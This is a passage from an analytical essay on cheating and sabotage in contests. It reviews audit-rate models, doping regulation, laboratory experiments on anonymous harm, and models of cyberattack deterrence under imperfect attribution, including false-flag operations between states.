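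Rivals are seldom equal. Stowe and Gilpatric model a contest in which one player has a lead, which may come from talent, luck or earlier play. At high audit rates, the trailing player has more incentive to cheat than the leader because they have less to lose. The leader has more incentive when audit rates are low, because the other player may otherwise close the gap by cheating.

Suppose the leader wins 70 percent of the time if she and her rival are both honest or both cheat, 80 percent if only she cheats, and 50 percent if only he cheats. If he is honest, an audit rate of 12.5 percent keeps her honest too, since cheating would risk a 70 percent chance of the prize to gain 10 percentage points. He has less to lose and more to gain, so keeping him honest against an honest leader takes an audit rate of 40 percent. If both are audited independently at a rate of 19 percent, and the prize passes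 to the other contestant when a winner is caught cheating, she cheats almost always and he cheats about three times in four.

Stowe and Gilpatric conclude that an organiser can prevent cheating more cheaply by auditing the trailing player more than the leader. This is compatible with Curry and Mongrain's advice to monitor the winner, which applies after the contest ends. Taken together, the two findings suggest that the organiser should check an underdog who wins most closely.

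Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, also finds that the favourite may be more likely to take drugs than the underdog, and may win less often than it would if nobody could dope. He criticises the International Olympic Committee's rules for punishing winners and losers alike. In his model, penalties that depend on the athlete's rank could prevent doping with fewer tests.

### Large fields

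A disqualified player loses only the chance of winning the prize. In a field of 100 equal players, an honest player has a 1 percent chance of winning and so has almost nothing to lose.

Evans, Gilpatric and colleagues (2006), in *Managerial incentives for compliance with environmental information disclosure programs*, give a formula for this. They study division managers who compete for promotion and can look more productive by secretly polluting more than their employer wants. Audits are joint, and the prize goes to the best performer who passes. Honesty is every manager's best choice if the audit rate is at least

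η = (P − 1/N) / (P + r/S)

where N is the number of contestants, P is a lone cheat's chance of finishing first, S is the prize spread and r is any penalty beyond disqualification, such as a damaged reputation. With two players, P at 0.7 and no further penalty, η is 0.286, as in the example.

Now suppose that cheating multiplies a player's strength by 7/3, which raises the chance of beating one equal rival from 50 to 70 percent. The audit rates needed are:

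| Number of players | Disqualification only | Disqualification plus a penalty worth a tenth of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 10 | 51% | 35% |
| 100 | 57% | 11% |

A small penalty does little to deter cheating in a contest between two, but a great deal in a field of 100. *Contests with doping* (Ryvkin, 2009) finds the same pattern. The best frequency of random testing rises with the number of participants, but adding even a very small penalty to expulsion makes testing more effective, especially in large tournaments.

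### When tighter control backfires

In some models, closer monitoring leads to more cheating. In *Cheating in Contests*, Mohan and Hazari (2016) let athletes choose how hard to train and how much to dope, and each athlete's chance of winning depends on their share of the total. If training and drugs are substitutes, stricter regulation, through either monitoring or a smaller prize, may increase doping, because it can discourage training and a dose of the drug adds more when an athlete trains less. If training and drugs are complements, so that each makes the other more useful, regulation always reduces training in their model.

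Music (2020), in *The Undesirable Consequences of Doping Regulations*, adds that stricter rules may increase the profits of athletes who dope, and may leave a naturally better athlete with a lower payoff than a weaker one. These proofs show that control can backfire, but not how often it does. For sabotage, the risk of this would be greatest where damaging a rival's project can replace work on one's own.

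*Why Zero Tolerance of Misconduct Is Undesirable in Contests* (Gilpatric and Reiser, 2017) shows that tolerating some misconduct can lead to less of it. The reason is marginal deterrence. Like the thief in Stigler's example, a player who faces disqualification for the mildest offence risks no further punishment by committing a worse one.

Suppose the example also has a mild form of cheating, which would raise a lone user's chance of winning to 0.6. If the organiser allows it, both players use it and their chances are equal again. Full cheating would then raise a player's chance only to about 0.61, so an audit rate of 0.18 is enough to deter it. At an audit rate of 0.2, with separate checks, both players therefore cheat fully under a total ban but only mildly under the tolerant rule. At a rate of 0.3, the ban deters all cheating, so tolerance only adds mild cheating. Gilpatric and Reiser describe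 a similar dilemma for an organiser who doesn't know how tempting misconduct will be. More tolerance reduces misconduct when the temptation is strong but increases it when the temptation is weak.

This argument depends on players being able to avoid all risk by staying within a clear limit. In *Optimal Contest Design When Policing Damaging Behavior*, Gilpatric and Hong (2023) drop this assumption. Their organiser sees only a noisy estimate of how aggressively each player behaved and disqualifies anyone whose estimate exceeds a limit, so the risk of disqualification rises gradually with aggression. The organiser should tolerate some aggression if it produces something of value, as when a pushy salesman brings in real sales. If the aggression is purely damaging, as sabotage nearly always is, the best limit is zero, although players still commit some.

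In Gilpatric and Hong's simulations, a large prize is of little use with light inspection. An organiser who places a low value on the players' output should offer a small prize and inspect nobody. Once that value reaches a threshold, the best gap between the winner's and loser's prizes jumps from 2.2 to 18, and the best inspection rate jumps from zero to 53 percent. Doubling the measurement error makes enforcement more expensive by raising that inspection rate to 72 percent, and it also makes a stricter limit optimal.

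### Mistaken and reluctant inspectors

Real inspectors also punish honest players. Berentsen gives the example of erythropoietin (EPO), a natural hormone that some cyclists injected. When he wrote, tests could not distinguish injected EPO from the body's own, so cycling's governing body set a limit on the proportion of red cells in riders' blood. A lower limit would catch more users but also more innocent riders. The governing body declared riders above the limit "unfit" and barred them from racing for at least fifteen days. Berentsen suspects that the authorities gave this health reason to avoid legal disputes.

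Suppose the organiser in the example wrongly disqualifies 10 percent of honest players and keeps forfeited prizes. An honest player's expected payoff is then only 0.45, and the organiser must catch about 36 percent of cheats, rather than 29 percent, to make honesty stable. Referees also miss fouls and penalise fair play, and a sufficiently bad referee is worse than none. Both mistakes are more common when players are good at hiding fouls or at diving to win free kicks.

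An inspector may also prefer not to test. The models so far assume that the organiser can commit to an audit rate, even though audits are wasteful if everyone is honest. Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher (2004), in *On Cheating and Whistleblowing*, drop that assumption. Their inspector decides after the contest whether to test the winner, and does so only if a test is likely enough to expose a cheat. Cheating can then never disappear, because if it did, the inspector would stop testing and contestants would start cheating again.

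Suppose a test costs 36 percent of what the inspector gains by exposing a cheat, the players are equally good, and a cheat always beats an honest player. The paper's formulas imply that each player cheats 20 percent of the time. If the only penalty is disqualification, the inspector tests 56 percent of winners. Adding a fine equal to the prize halves the testing to 28 percent, which saves the inspector money, but each player still cheats 20 percent of the time.

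Berentsen and colleagues propose asking the loser whether the winner cheated. A player who cheated and still lost knows that the winner also cheated, while an honest loser can't be sure and so keeps quiet. The inspector tests only winners whom the loser accuses, pays a small reward for a correct accusation, and fines the accuser for a false one. With a reward worth a tenth of the prize and a fine for cheating worth nine times the prize, cheating drops from 20 to about 10 percent, and the inspector tests winners in 1 percent of contests instead of about 6. The scheme depends on heavy punishments, and it rewards only players who cheated themselves.

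### How people respond to audits

People's behaviour in laboratory experiments matches these models only loosely. Stowe and Gilpatric report that participants in an experiment by Evans and colleagues responded more to changes in the audit rate than to changes in the penalty, and that their behaviour was closer to the theory when the audit rate varied.

Wu and Bayer's experiment on shared fines shows how far behaviour can depart from theory. When the contestant alone paid the fine, managers should in theory always have chosen to cheat and contestants never. Managers chose it about 80 percent of the time and contestants 42 to 45 percent. When managers had to pay a third of the fine, their rate fell to 56 percent with the higher fine and 62 percent with the lower one. In theory, it should have fallen to zero with the higher fine and stayed at 100 percent with the lower. Contestants, who now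 paid less, cheated more. Overall, sharing the higher fine reduced cheating by about 11 percentage points in the second half of the experiment, a result of borderline statistical significance.

People therefore respond to audits and fines in roughly the predicted direction, but without the predicted sharp switches in behaviour. An organiser who raised q from 0.28 to 0.29 should not expect cheating to stop.

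### Sabotage without an organiser

Unlike doping, sabotage leaves damage that can be found, and its victim has reasons to investigate that an inspector lacks, since finding the cause may stop the damage and save the project. In Berentsen and colleagues' inspection game, this would amount to a lower net cost of testing. If that cost fell from 36 to 19 percent of the gain from exposing a cheat, the rate of cheating would fall from 20 to 10 percent. This advantage is lost when the sabotage is so well hidden that the victim doesn't notice anything wrong.

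The loser also has a motive to accuse the winner falsely. Berentsen and colleagues assume that the loser doesn't inherit the prize. Passing it on, which helped a lot in the worked example, makes a false accusation more tempting. Suppose a loser knows that the winner was honest, but has a 10 percent chance of convincing the organiser that the winner cheated and so collecting a prize worth 100. The loser will try unless a failed accusation costs more than about 11. An organiser who fears false accusations may also be slow to believe true ones, as the student in the Michigan laboratory found when she became a suspect herself.

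When the contestants are firms, courts and regulators can do some of an organiser's work. They can award damages and fine the executives as well as the engineer who did the tampering. Wu and Bayer's result is most useful for deciding how to apply such fines. Voiding the prize is much harder. If a firm reaches the market first because it wrecked a competitor's prototype, a court can make it pay but can't easily give the competitor back the lost year or the customers who have already signed contracts.

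States competing for military or technological advantage have no organiser who can void the prize. A saboteur who gets caught keeps the lead it gained, and any penalty has to come from retaliation or from other states. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 and sabotage raises the chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, a gain worth 20. With disqualification, catching 29 percent of saboteurs is enough to deter the first act, with no further penalty. Without disqualification, the same detection rate deters it only if each caught saboteur also loses 70. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the loss has to be 200, twice the value of the prize, and the victim may suffer losses of its own in inflicting it.

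## Do people do more harm when they cannot be identified?

If no organiser can take the prize away, a saboteur has only the victim to fear, and a victim who doesn't know who is to blame cannot single out anyone to punish. The payoff formula therefore predicts more sabotage when the saboteur's identity stays secret. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by running the same game twice and changing only what the victim learns. Most of their results match the prediction, though not in every kind of contest, and fear of retaliation is only part of the reason. Some people harm strangers for no gain, and more of them do it when the damage could be mistaken for bad luck.

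### Contests with named and unnamed saboteurs

*Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) reports the closest test, a series of three-player contests with 180 students at the University of Bonn. Each group stayed together for 30 rounds. At the start of a round, every player could make effort more expensive for one or both rivals, at a cost of 5 points per rival. Players then chose their own effort, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner, giving each player a chance equal to their share of the group's effort. The winner received 1,500 points and each loser 500, so winning a round was worth an extra 83 cents. The instructions used the term "cost levels" and never mentioned sabotage.

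In half the groups, players learned who had sabotaged whom. In the other half, they saw only how much sabotage each player had received. Victims in both halves therefore knew that they had been deliberately sabotaged. A victim sabotaged twice also knew that both rivals were responsible, so the two halves differed only in whether a victim sabotaged once could tell which rival had done it.

In theory, the names should have made no difference. Sabotage was so cheap that selfish players should have sabotaged both rivals in every round. Real players used only about half of their opportunities:

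| Type of group | Sabotage when the saboteur is unnamed | Sabotage when the saboteur is named |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal players | 48% | 54% |
| Two strong players and one weak | 55% | 40% |
| One strong player and two weak | 63% | 53% |

A strong player here is one whose effort costs less. Naming the saboteur reduced sabotage in both kinds of unequal group, but each cell contains only ten groups, and the evidence for the drop in the last row is weak. The reduction came entirely from the two players of the same type. The lone strong player, if anything, sabotaged more when named, at a rate of 61 percent instead of 50.

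Naming the saboteur did not reduce sabotage among three equal players. Chowdhury and Gürtler recommend that contest organisers make sabotage publicly observable and let the same players meet more than once, so that victims can retaliate. The result for equal players is a reason for caution about this advice, because extra sabotage tends to be worth most in close contests.

When saboteurs were named, players in all three types of group were more likely to sabotage a rival who had sabotaged them in the previous round. When saboteurs were unnamed, players still retaliated, but less accurately. In groups with two strong players, a strong player whom exactly one rival had just sabotaged went on to sabotage both rivals in the next round 46 percent of the time if the saboteur was unnamed and 21 percent if the saboteur was named. The figures for sabotaging only one rival were 25 and 40 percent. Some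 of these players would have sabotaged someone anyway, but anonymity clearly didn't stop victims from sabotaging others. It made them more likely to hit an innocent player along with the guilty one.

With only two contestants, the saboteur's identity is rarely in doubt, and the threat of retaliation depends on whether the two will meet again. In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had participants compete at a real task over a series of tournaments, either against the same opponent throughout or against changing ones. Those with a fixed opponent chose sabotage less often, but when they did, they sabotaged more. They also used sabotage much less effectively. The prospect of meeting the victim again seems to have deterred some players altogether without limiting the rest, like the fixed penalty in the two-player illustration. Some of the heavier sabotage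 may have been retaliation.

In 2009, a rule change in judo removed the consequence of a fighter's first foul. Everyone can see who committed a foul in judo, so the change tests only the effect of punishment. Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that the share of fighters who finished a bout without a penalty fell from 66.3 to 42.3 percent, while the average number of penalties rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Lower-ranked fighters committed more of these fouls, and higher-ranked fighters were more often the target.

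Those averages imply that more than half of the increase came from second and later penalties, even though two penalties gave the opponent the same score as before. This may be because referees became more willing to penalise a fighter once the first penalty was only a warning. If so, the figures overstate how much the fighters' behaviour changed.

### Harm that brings no gain

A contestant who sabotages more when they cannot be identified may simply be pursuing the prize at lower risk. To find out whether anonymity has any other effect, researchers have removed the prize. *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) reports an experiment at Tilburg University in which 40 students in fixed pairs earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings. Students neither paid to do this nor gained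 from it, so it was spite rather than sabotage in a contest.

In the open version, each player saw exactly how much their partner had destroyed. In the hidden version, each player also lost a random amount of up to €1.60 and saw only their total loss. Students destroyed some of their partner's money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open version and 39.4 percent in the hidden one. Destruction soon became rare in the open version but showed no sign of declining in the hidden one.

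Destruction was not always hidden, because a loss above €1.60 proved that the partner had destroyed something. A student who destroyed the full 80 cents would be exposed in 8 of the 17 equally likely draws, and one who destroyed 10 cents in only 1. When students destroyed anything in the hidden version, they destroyed about 41 cents on average, so they did not keep to the amounts least likely to expose them.

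Victims in the open version retaliated immediately, while in the hidden version, the amount a student destroyed had no noticeable relation to the loss that student had just suffered. But the Bonn students retaliated widely when they didn't know the culprit, probably because they knew someone had harmed them on purpose, whereas the Tilburg students could seldom tell deliberate harm from bad luck. A saboteur who wants to avoid retaliation may therefore be safer making the damage look accidental than merely hiding who did it.

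The gap is statistically significant, even in the first round alone, but its exact size is unreliable because the sample was only twenty pairs and the two versions differed in more than secrecy. The hidden version had eight rounds instead of ten, and paid €1.20 per questionnaire instead of €0.80 to make up for the random losses.

### Fear, conscience or suspicion

Abbink and Sadrieh think that the students in the open version held back because they feared retaliation, and that those in the hidden version enjoyed being nasty. They also mention "pre-emptive retaliation", in which players destroy their partner's money because they expect the partner to destroy theirs. The cover of random losses might also make doing harm feel less wrong, because people find it easier to excuse damage that chance could have done anyway. A repeated game with random losses cannot separate these explanations, but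 other designs remove them one at a time.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) gave two players the same amount of money and let each destroy some of the other's, at a cost of one unit for every five destroyed. The players met only once, so neither had to fear retaliation. In one version, chance might destroy the other player's money anyway, which could hide a player's choice to destroy it. Destruction rose significantly with this cover. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a survey of such games published by the University of Reading, gives the rates as 10 percent without cover and 25.8 percent with it.

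Even in a single round, players might destroy money because they suspect the other player will use the cover to do the same. Jeon and Mago report that 85.7 percent of those who destroyed money without cover expected the other player to do so too, compared with 56.3 percent of those who destroyed it with cover. By these figures, players who destroyed money without expecting the other to do so made up about 1.4 percent of all participants without cover and 11.3 percent with it. That difference accounts for roughly 10 of the 16 percentage points by which destruction rose. This suggests that most of the increase had little to do with suspicion, though people who have just harmed a stranger may not be honest about what they expected, even with themselves.

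*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem. In the experiment, 795 Slovak university students each had €10 and could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of a stranger's money. They stated in advance what they would do if the stranger had not destroyed any of theirs. Neither retaliation nor suspicion could explain destroying the stranger's money in that case, and only 4 percent of students chose to do so when deciding alone.

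Other students made the same choice as one of three anonymous group members. The experimenters picked one member's decision at random and applied it to the whole group, and nobody in the group learned whose it was. Destruction rose to 13 percent. The students who decided alone had also been anonymous, so the group gave its members no extra protection from the victim, but it did give them a way to feel less responsible. Each member's decision also had only a one-in-three chance of counting, which lowered both the expected cost and the expected harm of choosing to destroy, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feeling less responsible.

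When group members sat together and knew they would see one another's choices, the rate was 7 percent. After four minutes of discussion and a joint decision, it was 2 percent, although the discussion always came last, which may have affected the result. Bauer and colleagues found that being hidden in a group had the same effect in a nationally representative online sample of 4,243 Slovak adults, and in another sample of 3,349 who could also choose to be kind.

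Experimenters can test whether people attack out of suspicion by comparing a game in which both players can strike with one in which only one can. Jeon and Mago describe a one-round experiment by Simunovic and colleagues in which about half of the participants struck first when the other player could also strike, but only 4 percent did when the other player could not. When given a way to defend themselves instead, most of those who had struck chose it. In a longer game by Abbink and de Haan, a player could pay to wipe out the partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players could do this and zero when only one could.

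| Study | What changed | Could fear of retaliation explain the result? | Could moral cost? | Could suspicion? | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbink and Sadrieh | Random losses gave cover, over many rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.5% to 39.4% |
| Abbink and Herrmann | Random losses gave cover, in one round | No | Yes | Yes | 10% to 25.8% |
| Bauer and colleagues | A group gave cover, and the stranger was known to be harmless | No | Yes | No | 4% to 13% |
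| Simunovic and colleagues | The other player could strike too | No | No | Yes | 4% to about 50% |

The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the games had different prices and different rewards for moving first. Suspicion has a very large effect in the last row partly because a successful first strike protected the striker by disarming the victim, which hidden sabotage seldom does so completely.

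Researchers disagree about whether people destroy for pleasure. Jeon and Mago point to two other one-sided games, where 11 percent of players in one and 15.5 percent in the other harmed someone who could not harm them. Destruction was free in the game with the 11 percent rate, whereas Abbink and de Haan's players had to pay for it. If people enjoy doing harm only when it is free, that enjoyment would matter little to a saboteur who has to prepare an attack.

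### What the wider evidence says about secrecy

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) presents two meta-analyses, one of 95 studies with 24,086 participants and another of 51 studies of games like Abbink and Sadrieh's. All the studies involved harm that a player interested only in money would not do. On average, participants took about 30 percent of their opportunities to destroy someone's income. The rate ranged from 14 percent in games about cooperation to 60 percent in games built around feuds.

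Whether the victim could observe the harm made no clear difference to how often people did it in either meta-analysis. In the full set of studies, people did harm about 1 percentage point more often when the victim could observe it, after adjusting for other features of the experiments. In the smaller set, they did harm about 3 points less often. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

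This is hard to reconcile with the gap between 8.5 and 39.4 percent. The discrepancy may arise partly because the meta-analyses compare different games, played for different stakes in different countries, while Abbink and Sadrieh compared two versions of the same game. Victims who see the harm may also often learn nothing useful. In a single round between strangers, they may know that someone destroyed the money on purpose, but they don't know who and can't retaliate. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat the Tilburg result as typical.

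Destruction was 15 to 20 percentage points less common when bystanders could observe it but the victim could not. That would fit the moral explanation, because it suggests that people care about how they look to bystanders, but it rests on only 4 of the 346 treatments in the analysis. More evidence supports the effect of playing a single round. In the smaller set of studies, destruction was about 13 percentage points more common in one-round games than in repeated ones, as one would expect if the prospect of retaliation restrains people.

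Complete anonymity doesn't always lead to the most harm either. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia. When participants had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen, 15.8 percent destroyed money. When only the other participants couldn't identify them, 29.8 percent did. When the experimenter couldn't identify them either, the rate was 19.4 percent, although the moral explanation in its simplest form would predict the highest rate there. People who do harm anonymously still know they did it, whereas random losses and shared decisions let them doubt whether their own choice made any difference.

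### From students to firms and states

The participants in these games were competing for cents or a few euros, and some may have been bored. Jeon and Mago report that destruction became less common when Müller and colleagues gave participants something else to do, and almost disappeared when the instructions described the money as the group's common property. Bauer and colleagues likewise found less destruction among adults who also had the option of being kind. The overall rate of harm in a laboratory is therefore a very poor guide to how often a firm would attack a competitor. The difference between two versions of the same game is more informative, since boredom should affect both.

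The use of students is a smaller problem than it looks. Bauer and colleagues' main result held among representative samples of adults, and Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories. They also found no sign that journals favour studies with high rates of destruction. Small stakes are a more serious weakness. Jeon and Mago report that when Masclet and Rebière compared real with hypothetical payments, real money slightly reduced destruction but left the pattern of people's choices unchanged. This suggests that playing for a few euros rather than nothing makes little difference, but it isn't evidence of how people would behave with a market or a war at stake. Larger stakes raise both the value of winning and the damage that retaliation can do, and these experiments don't show which would matter more.

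Firms and states also make decisions differently from students at separate computers. A secret operation is usually hidden from the victim but not from the managers or ministers who approve it. The nearest matches in Bauer and colleagues' experiment are the groups whose members could see one another's choices and the groups that decided together. Both destroyed less than the groups with full cover. But the same students also played a game in which they could take €4 from a stranger to gain €2, and there both group cover and group discussion made them less cooperative. Discussion seems to reduce harm that is pointless and costly, but not harm that benefits the people who do it. Sabotage in a contest is meant to benefit the saboteur, so the moral restraint that discussion seemed to restore in the destruction game may be weak there.

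Saboteurs in the laboratory also have unusually good information. Every participant in Tilburg knew the exact range of the random losses, and no victim could investigate. A real attacker has to create and pay for the cover, and guess how well it will hold up against a victim who may hire experts or wait for someone to talk. Retaliation in the laboratory was also limited, usually to the same small amount that the first player could destroy. A government can reasonably infer from these experiments that a victim who suspects an attack may hit back at the wrong party, but it cannot infer from the Tilburg figures that secrecy would make its rivals almost five times as likely to attack.

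## What happens when the victim must guess who attacked?

In the Bonn contests, victims who could not tell which rival had sabotaged them often hit an innocent player along with the guilty one. A government has more reason to hesitate, because retaliating against the wrong country can start a new fight. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a victim who weighs that risk. In the model, a saboteur's safety depends partly on how badly everyone else behaves, because a victim who already suspects someone else is less likely to punish the real culprit.

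### Attackers, signals and errors

The model has several potential attackers and one defender. With probability γ, one randomly chosen attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to use it. Otherwise nobody can attack. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about a possible attack, such as which systems failed, where the traffic came from and the style of the malicious code. It can retaliate against one or more attackers, or do nothing.

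One of the signals the defender can get, the null signal, means business as usual. Any other signal is a false alarm if nobody has attacked. In 2018, for example, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.

A detection failure occurs when an attack produces only the null signal, as when Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetence for the damage that the Stuxnet worm did to its centrifuges. Misidentification occurs when the victim notices an attack but blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action over Iraq, the Department of Defense found intruders taking sensitive data from its networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi. In the investigation, known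 as Solar Sunrise, officials first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Attacker *i* gains xᵢ from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so xᵢ is the gain as a fraction of the loss from retaliation. Only the attacker knows xᵢ, which can vary from one opportunity to the next. The defender gains yᵢ by retaliating against attacker *i* if it is guilty, perhaps because this stops an attack in progress, builds a reputation or satisfies a wish for revenge. If attacker *i* is innocent, retaliating gives the defender yᵢ − 1, which is a loss. A correct retaliation never fully makes up for the attack, so the defender would always rather not be attacked.

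Because yᵢ is never negative, a defender who knew the culprit would be willing to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues therefore set aside the main worry of Cold War deterrence theory, that a threat might be a bluff, and study only the problem of evidence.

### How suspicion spreads

An attacker compares the gain from an attack with the extra retaliation that it brings. It attacks if xᵢ is greater than

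xᵢ* = Σₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) × rᵢˢ

Here πᵢˢ is the probability of signal s when *i* attacks, π₀ˢ is its probability when nobody does, and rᵢˢ is the chance that the defender retaliates against *i* after that signal. The formula subtracts π₀ˢ because a potential attacker who holds back may still suffer retaliation after a false alarm. As in Polinsky and Shavell's formula for mistaken penalties, punishing the innocent reduces the incentive to behave well.

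The defender uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out how likely it is that *i* is guilty:

βᵢˢ = γpᵢπᵢˢ / [nπ₀ˢ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼˢ − π₀ˢ)]

Here, n is the number of attackers and pᵢ is the probability that *i* attacks when it has the opportunity. The top of the fraction measures how often the signal comes from an attack by *i*, and the bottom measures how often the signal appears for any reason. The defender retaliates if yᵢ is greater than 1 − βᵢˢ, the probability that *i* is innocent. A defender with a lot to gain from retaliation will therefore act on weaker evidence.

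In an original example with invented numbers, two attackers, A and B, face one defender, and γ is 0.5. The defender's only alarm sounds after 60 percent of attacks and 5 percent of the time when nobody has attacked. It does not indicate who attacked. The defender's gain from a correct retaliation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.85. With this upper limit, the defender never finds it worthwhile to retaliate without an alarm.

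Suppose each attacker uses 20 percent of its opportunities, and then A raises its rate to 60 percent while B's stays the same.

| | Both attack with probability 0.2 | A attacks with probability 0.6, B with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that A is guilty after an alarm | 0.286 | 0.563 |
| Belief that B is guilty after an alarm | 0.286 | 0.188 |
| Belief that the alarm is false | 0.429 | 0.250 |
| Alarms followed by retaliation against A | 16% | 49% |
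| Alarms followed by retaliation against B | 16% | 4.4% |
| Gain that B needs to make an attack worthwhile | 0.088 | 0.024 |

B hides its attacks no better than before, and the defender's alarm works just as well. But B now needs only about a quarter of the earlier gain to make an attack worthwhile, because the defender puts most of the blame on A. Baliga and colleagues call this an endogenous strategic complementarity, meaning that aggression by one attacker encourages aggression by the others even though none of them cares directly what the others do.

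The second column shows only one step toward the new equilibrium. With a lower threshold, B will attack more often, which will make it more suspect again. To find where B's attack rate settles, suppose its gain is equally likely to be anything from −0.712 to 0.288, so it exceeds 0.088 at one opportunity in five. Suppose also that A gains too much to be deterred at 60 percent of its opportunities and has nothing to gain at the rest. B would at first want to attack at about 26 percent of its opportunities, but its rate settles at about 24 percent, where it attacks only if its gain exceeds 0.045. A's aggression thus raises B's attack rate by about a fifth.

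Baliga and colleagues prove that their model has only one equilibrium, so this feedback can't produce both a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. Models of crime waves can have both, because more crime overstretches the police and so encourages still more crime. To see why their model can't, suppose it had two equilibria, and take the attacker whose attack rate rises by the largest proportion from the first to the second. That attacker would be at least as suspect in the second after every alarm, so it would face at least as much retaliation and have no reason to attack more. Suspicion depends mainly on how the attackers compare with one another, so they can't all become less suspect by attacking more. If A and B both doubled their rates from 20 to 40 percent, the defender's belief in each one's guilt would rise from 0.286 to 0.375, because a smaller share of the alarms would be false.

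The same mechanism narrows the differences between attackers. When the defender's evidence is equally good against every attacker, a naturally more aggressive one still attacks more often, but it faces more retaliation and so waits for larger gains, while a less aggressive one can attack for smaller gains. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky warns that if the United States always retaliates first against Russia and China, it gives North Korea and Iran impunity.

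### When better evidence helps and when it backfires

The following table uses the same example to show the effect of better evidence. Both attackers still take 20 percent of their opportunities to attack. In the last row, the defender has two alarms, one for each attacker. After an attack, the correct alarm sounds 57.5 percent of the time and the wrong one 2.5 percent. When nobody has attacked, each alarm sounds 2.5 percent of the time.

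| Change in the defender's evidence | Belief in the suspect's guilt | Chance of retaliation after the alarm | Gain needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 16% | 0.088 |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 2% | 0.385 | 28% | 0.160 |
| Detection rises from 60% to 90% | 0.333 | 22% | 0.183 |
| The alarm usually points at the right attacker | 0.548 | 47% | 0.257 |

These are first steps too, but Baliga and colleagues prove that the full effect goes in the same direction. If a change in the evidence means that every attacker would need a larger gain to justify attacking, with attack rates held at their old levels, then no attacker attacks more in the new equilibrium. Reducing false alarms therefore always helps. Better detection also helps if it doesn't change how well the defender can identify the attacker, or if the newly detected attacks can never lead to retaliation against the wrong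 party.

Missing an attack can be better than noticing it and suspecting the wrong attacker. Solar Sunrise may have taught American officials that they could not tell Iraqi attacks from those of independent hackers. If this made them unwilling to retaliate against Iraq, they would have been better off unable to detect the hackers at all. The hackers faced no retaliation anyway, and a signal pointing to Iraq would have been more convincing if officials could not detect the hackers' attacks.

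Conversely, deterrence can be destroyed when the victim stops missing some attacks but misidentifies the attacker instead. In one of the paper's examples, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. When it does detect an attack, it sees one of two signals. One usually indicates Israel, and the other always indicates Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates after either signal, so Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent.

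Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these look like Saudi ones. The signal that used to come only from Saudi attacks would now, at the old attack rates, come from them only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. This makes the other signal less reliable, because some Saudi attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence that Israel is behind that signal drops from 76 to 62 percent, and Iran stops retaliating altogether. In the new equilibrium, Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can, although Iran misses fewer attacks.

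Better identification can also backfire when there is only one possible attacker. Suppose that an alarm pointing to North Korea sounds after 75 percent of North Korean attacks and 25 percent of the time when there was no attack. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the defender will retaliate only if it is at least 50 percent sure that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

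Now the defender discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. The defender always retaliates against those attacks. But an alarm without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have contained the code. The defender therefore retaliates after only a third of such alarms, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) reports Baliga's advice to improve detection and identification together.

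These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement can't backfire in this way, because attackers don't change their behaviour in response. A defender who advertises its skill at tracing attacks, as American officials have done, gives up that protection in the hope of deterring more attacks.

### False flags

An attacker can also imitate another attacker so that the victim blames the wrong one, which is called a false-flag operation. American authorities say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, attacked computer systems during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang and used North Korean internet addresses to divert suspicion. North Korea was a plausible culprit because of its earlier operations, including the hack of Sony Pictures. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations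 in the Middle East.

Baliga and colleagues add false flags to their model by letting one attacker imitate any of the others. All else being equal, it prefers to imitate an aggressive attacker, since the defender will readily believe that such an attacker is guilty. It also prefers one whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. Because that attacker's own attacks nearly always produce evidence against it, such evidence strongly incriminates it and largely clears everyone else. But the more often the imitator uses one disguise, the more suspicious the defender is of that disguise and the less it helps, so the imitator may vary whom it imitates.

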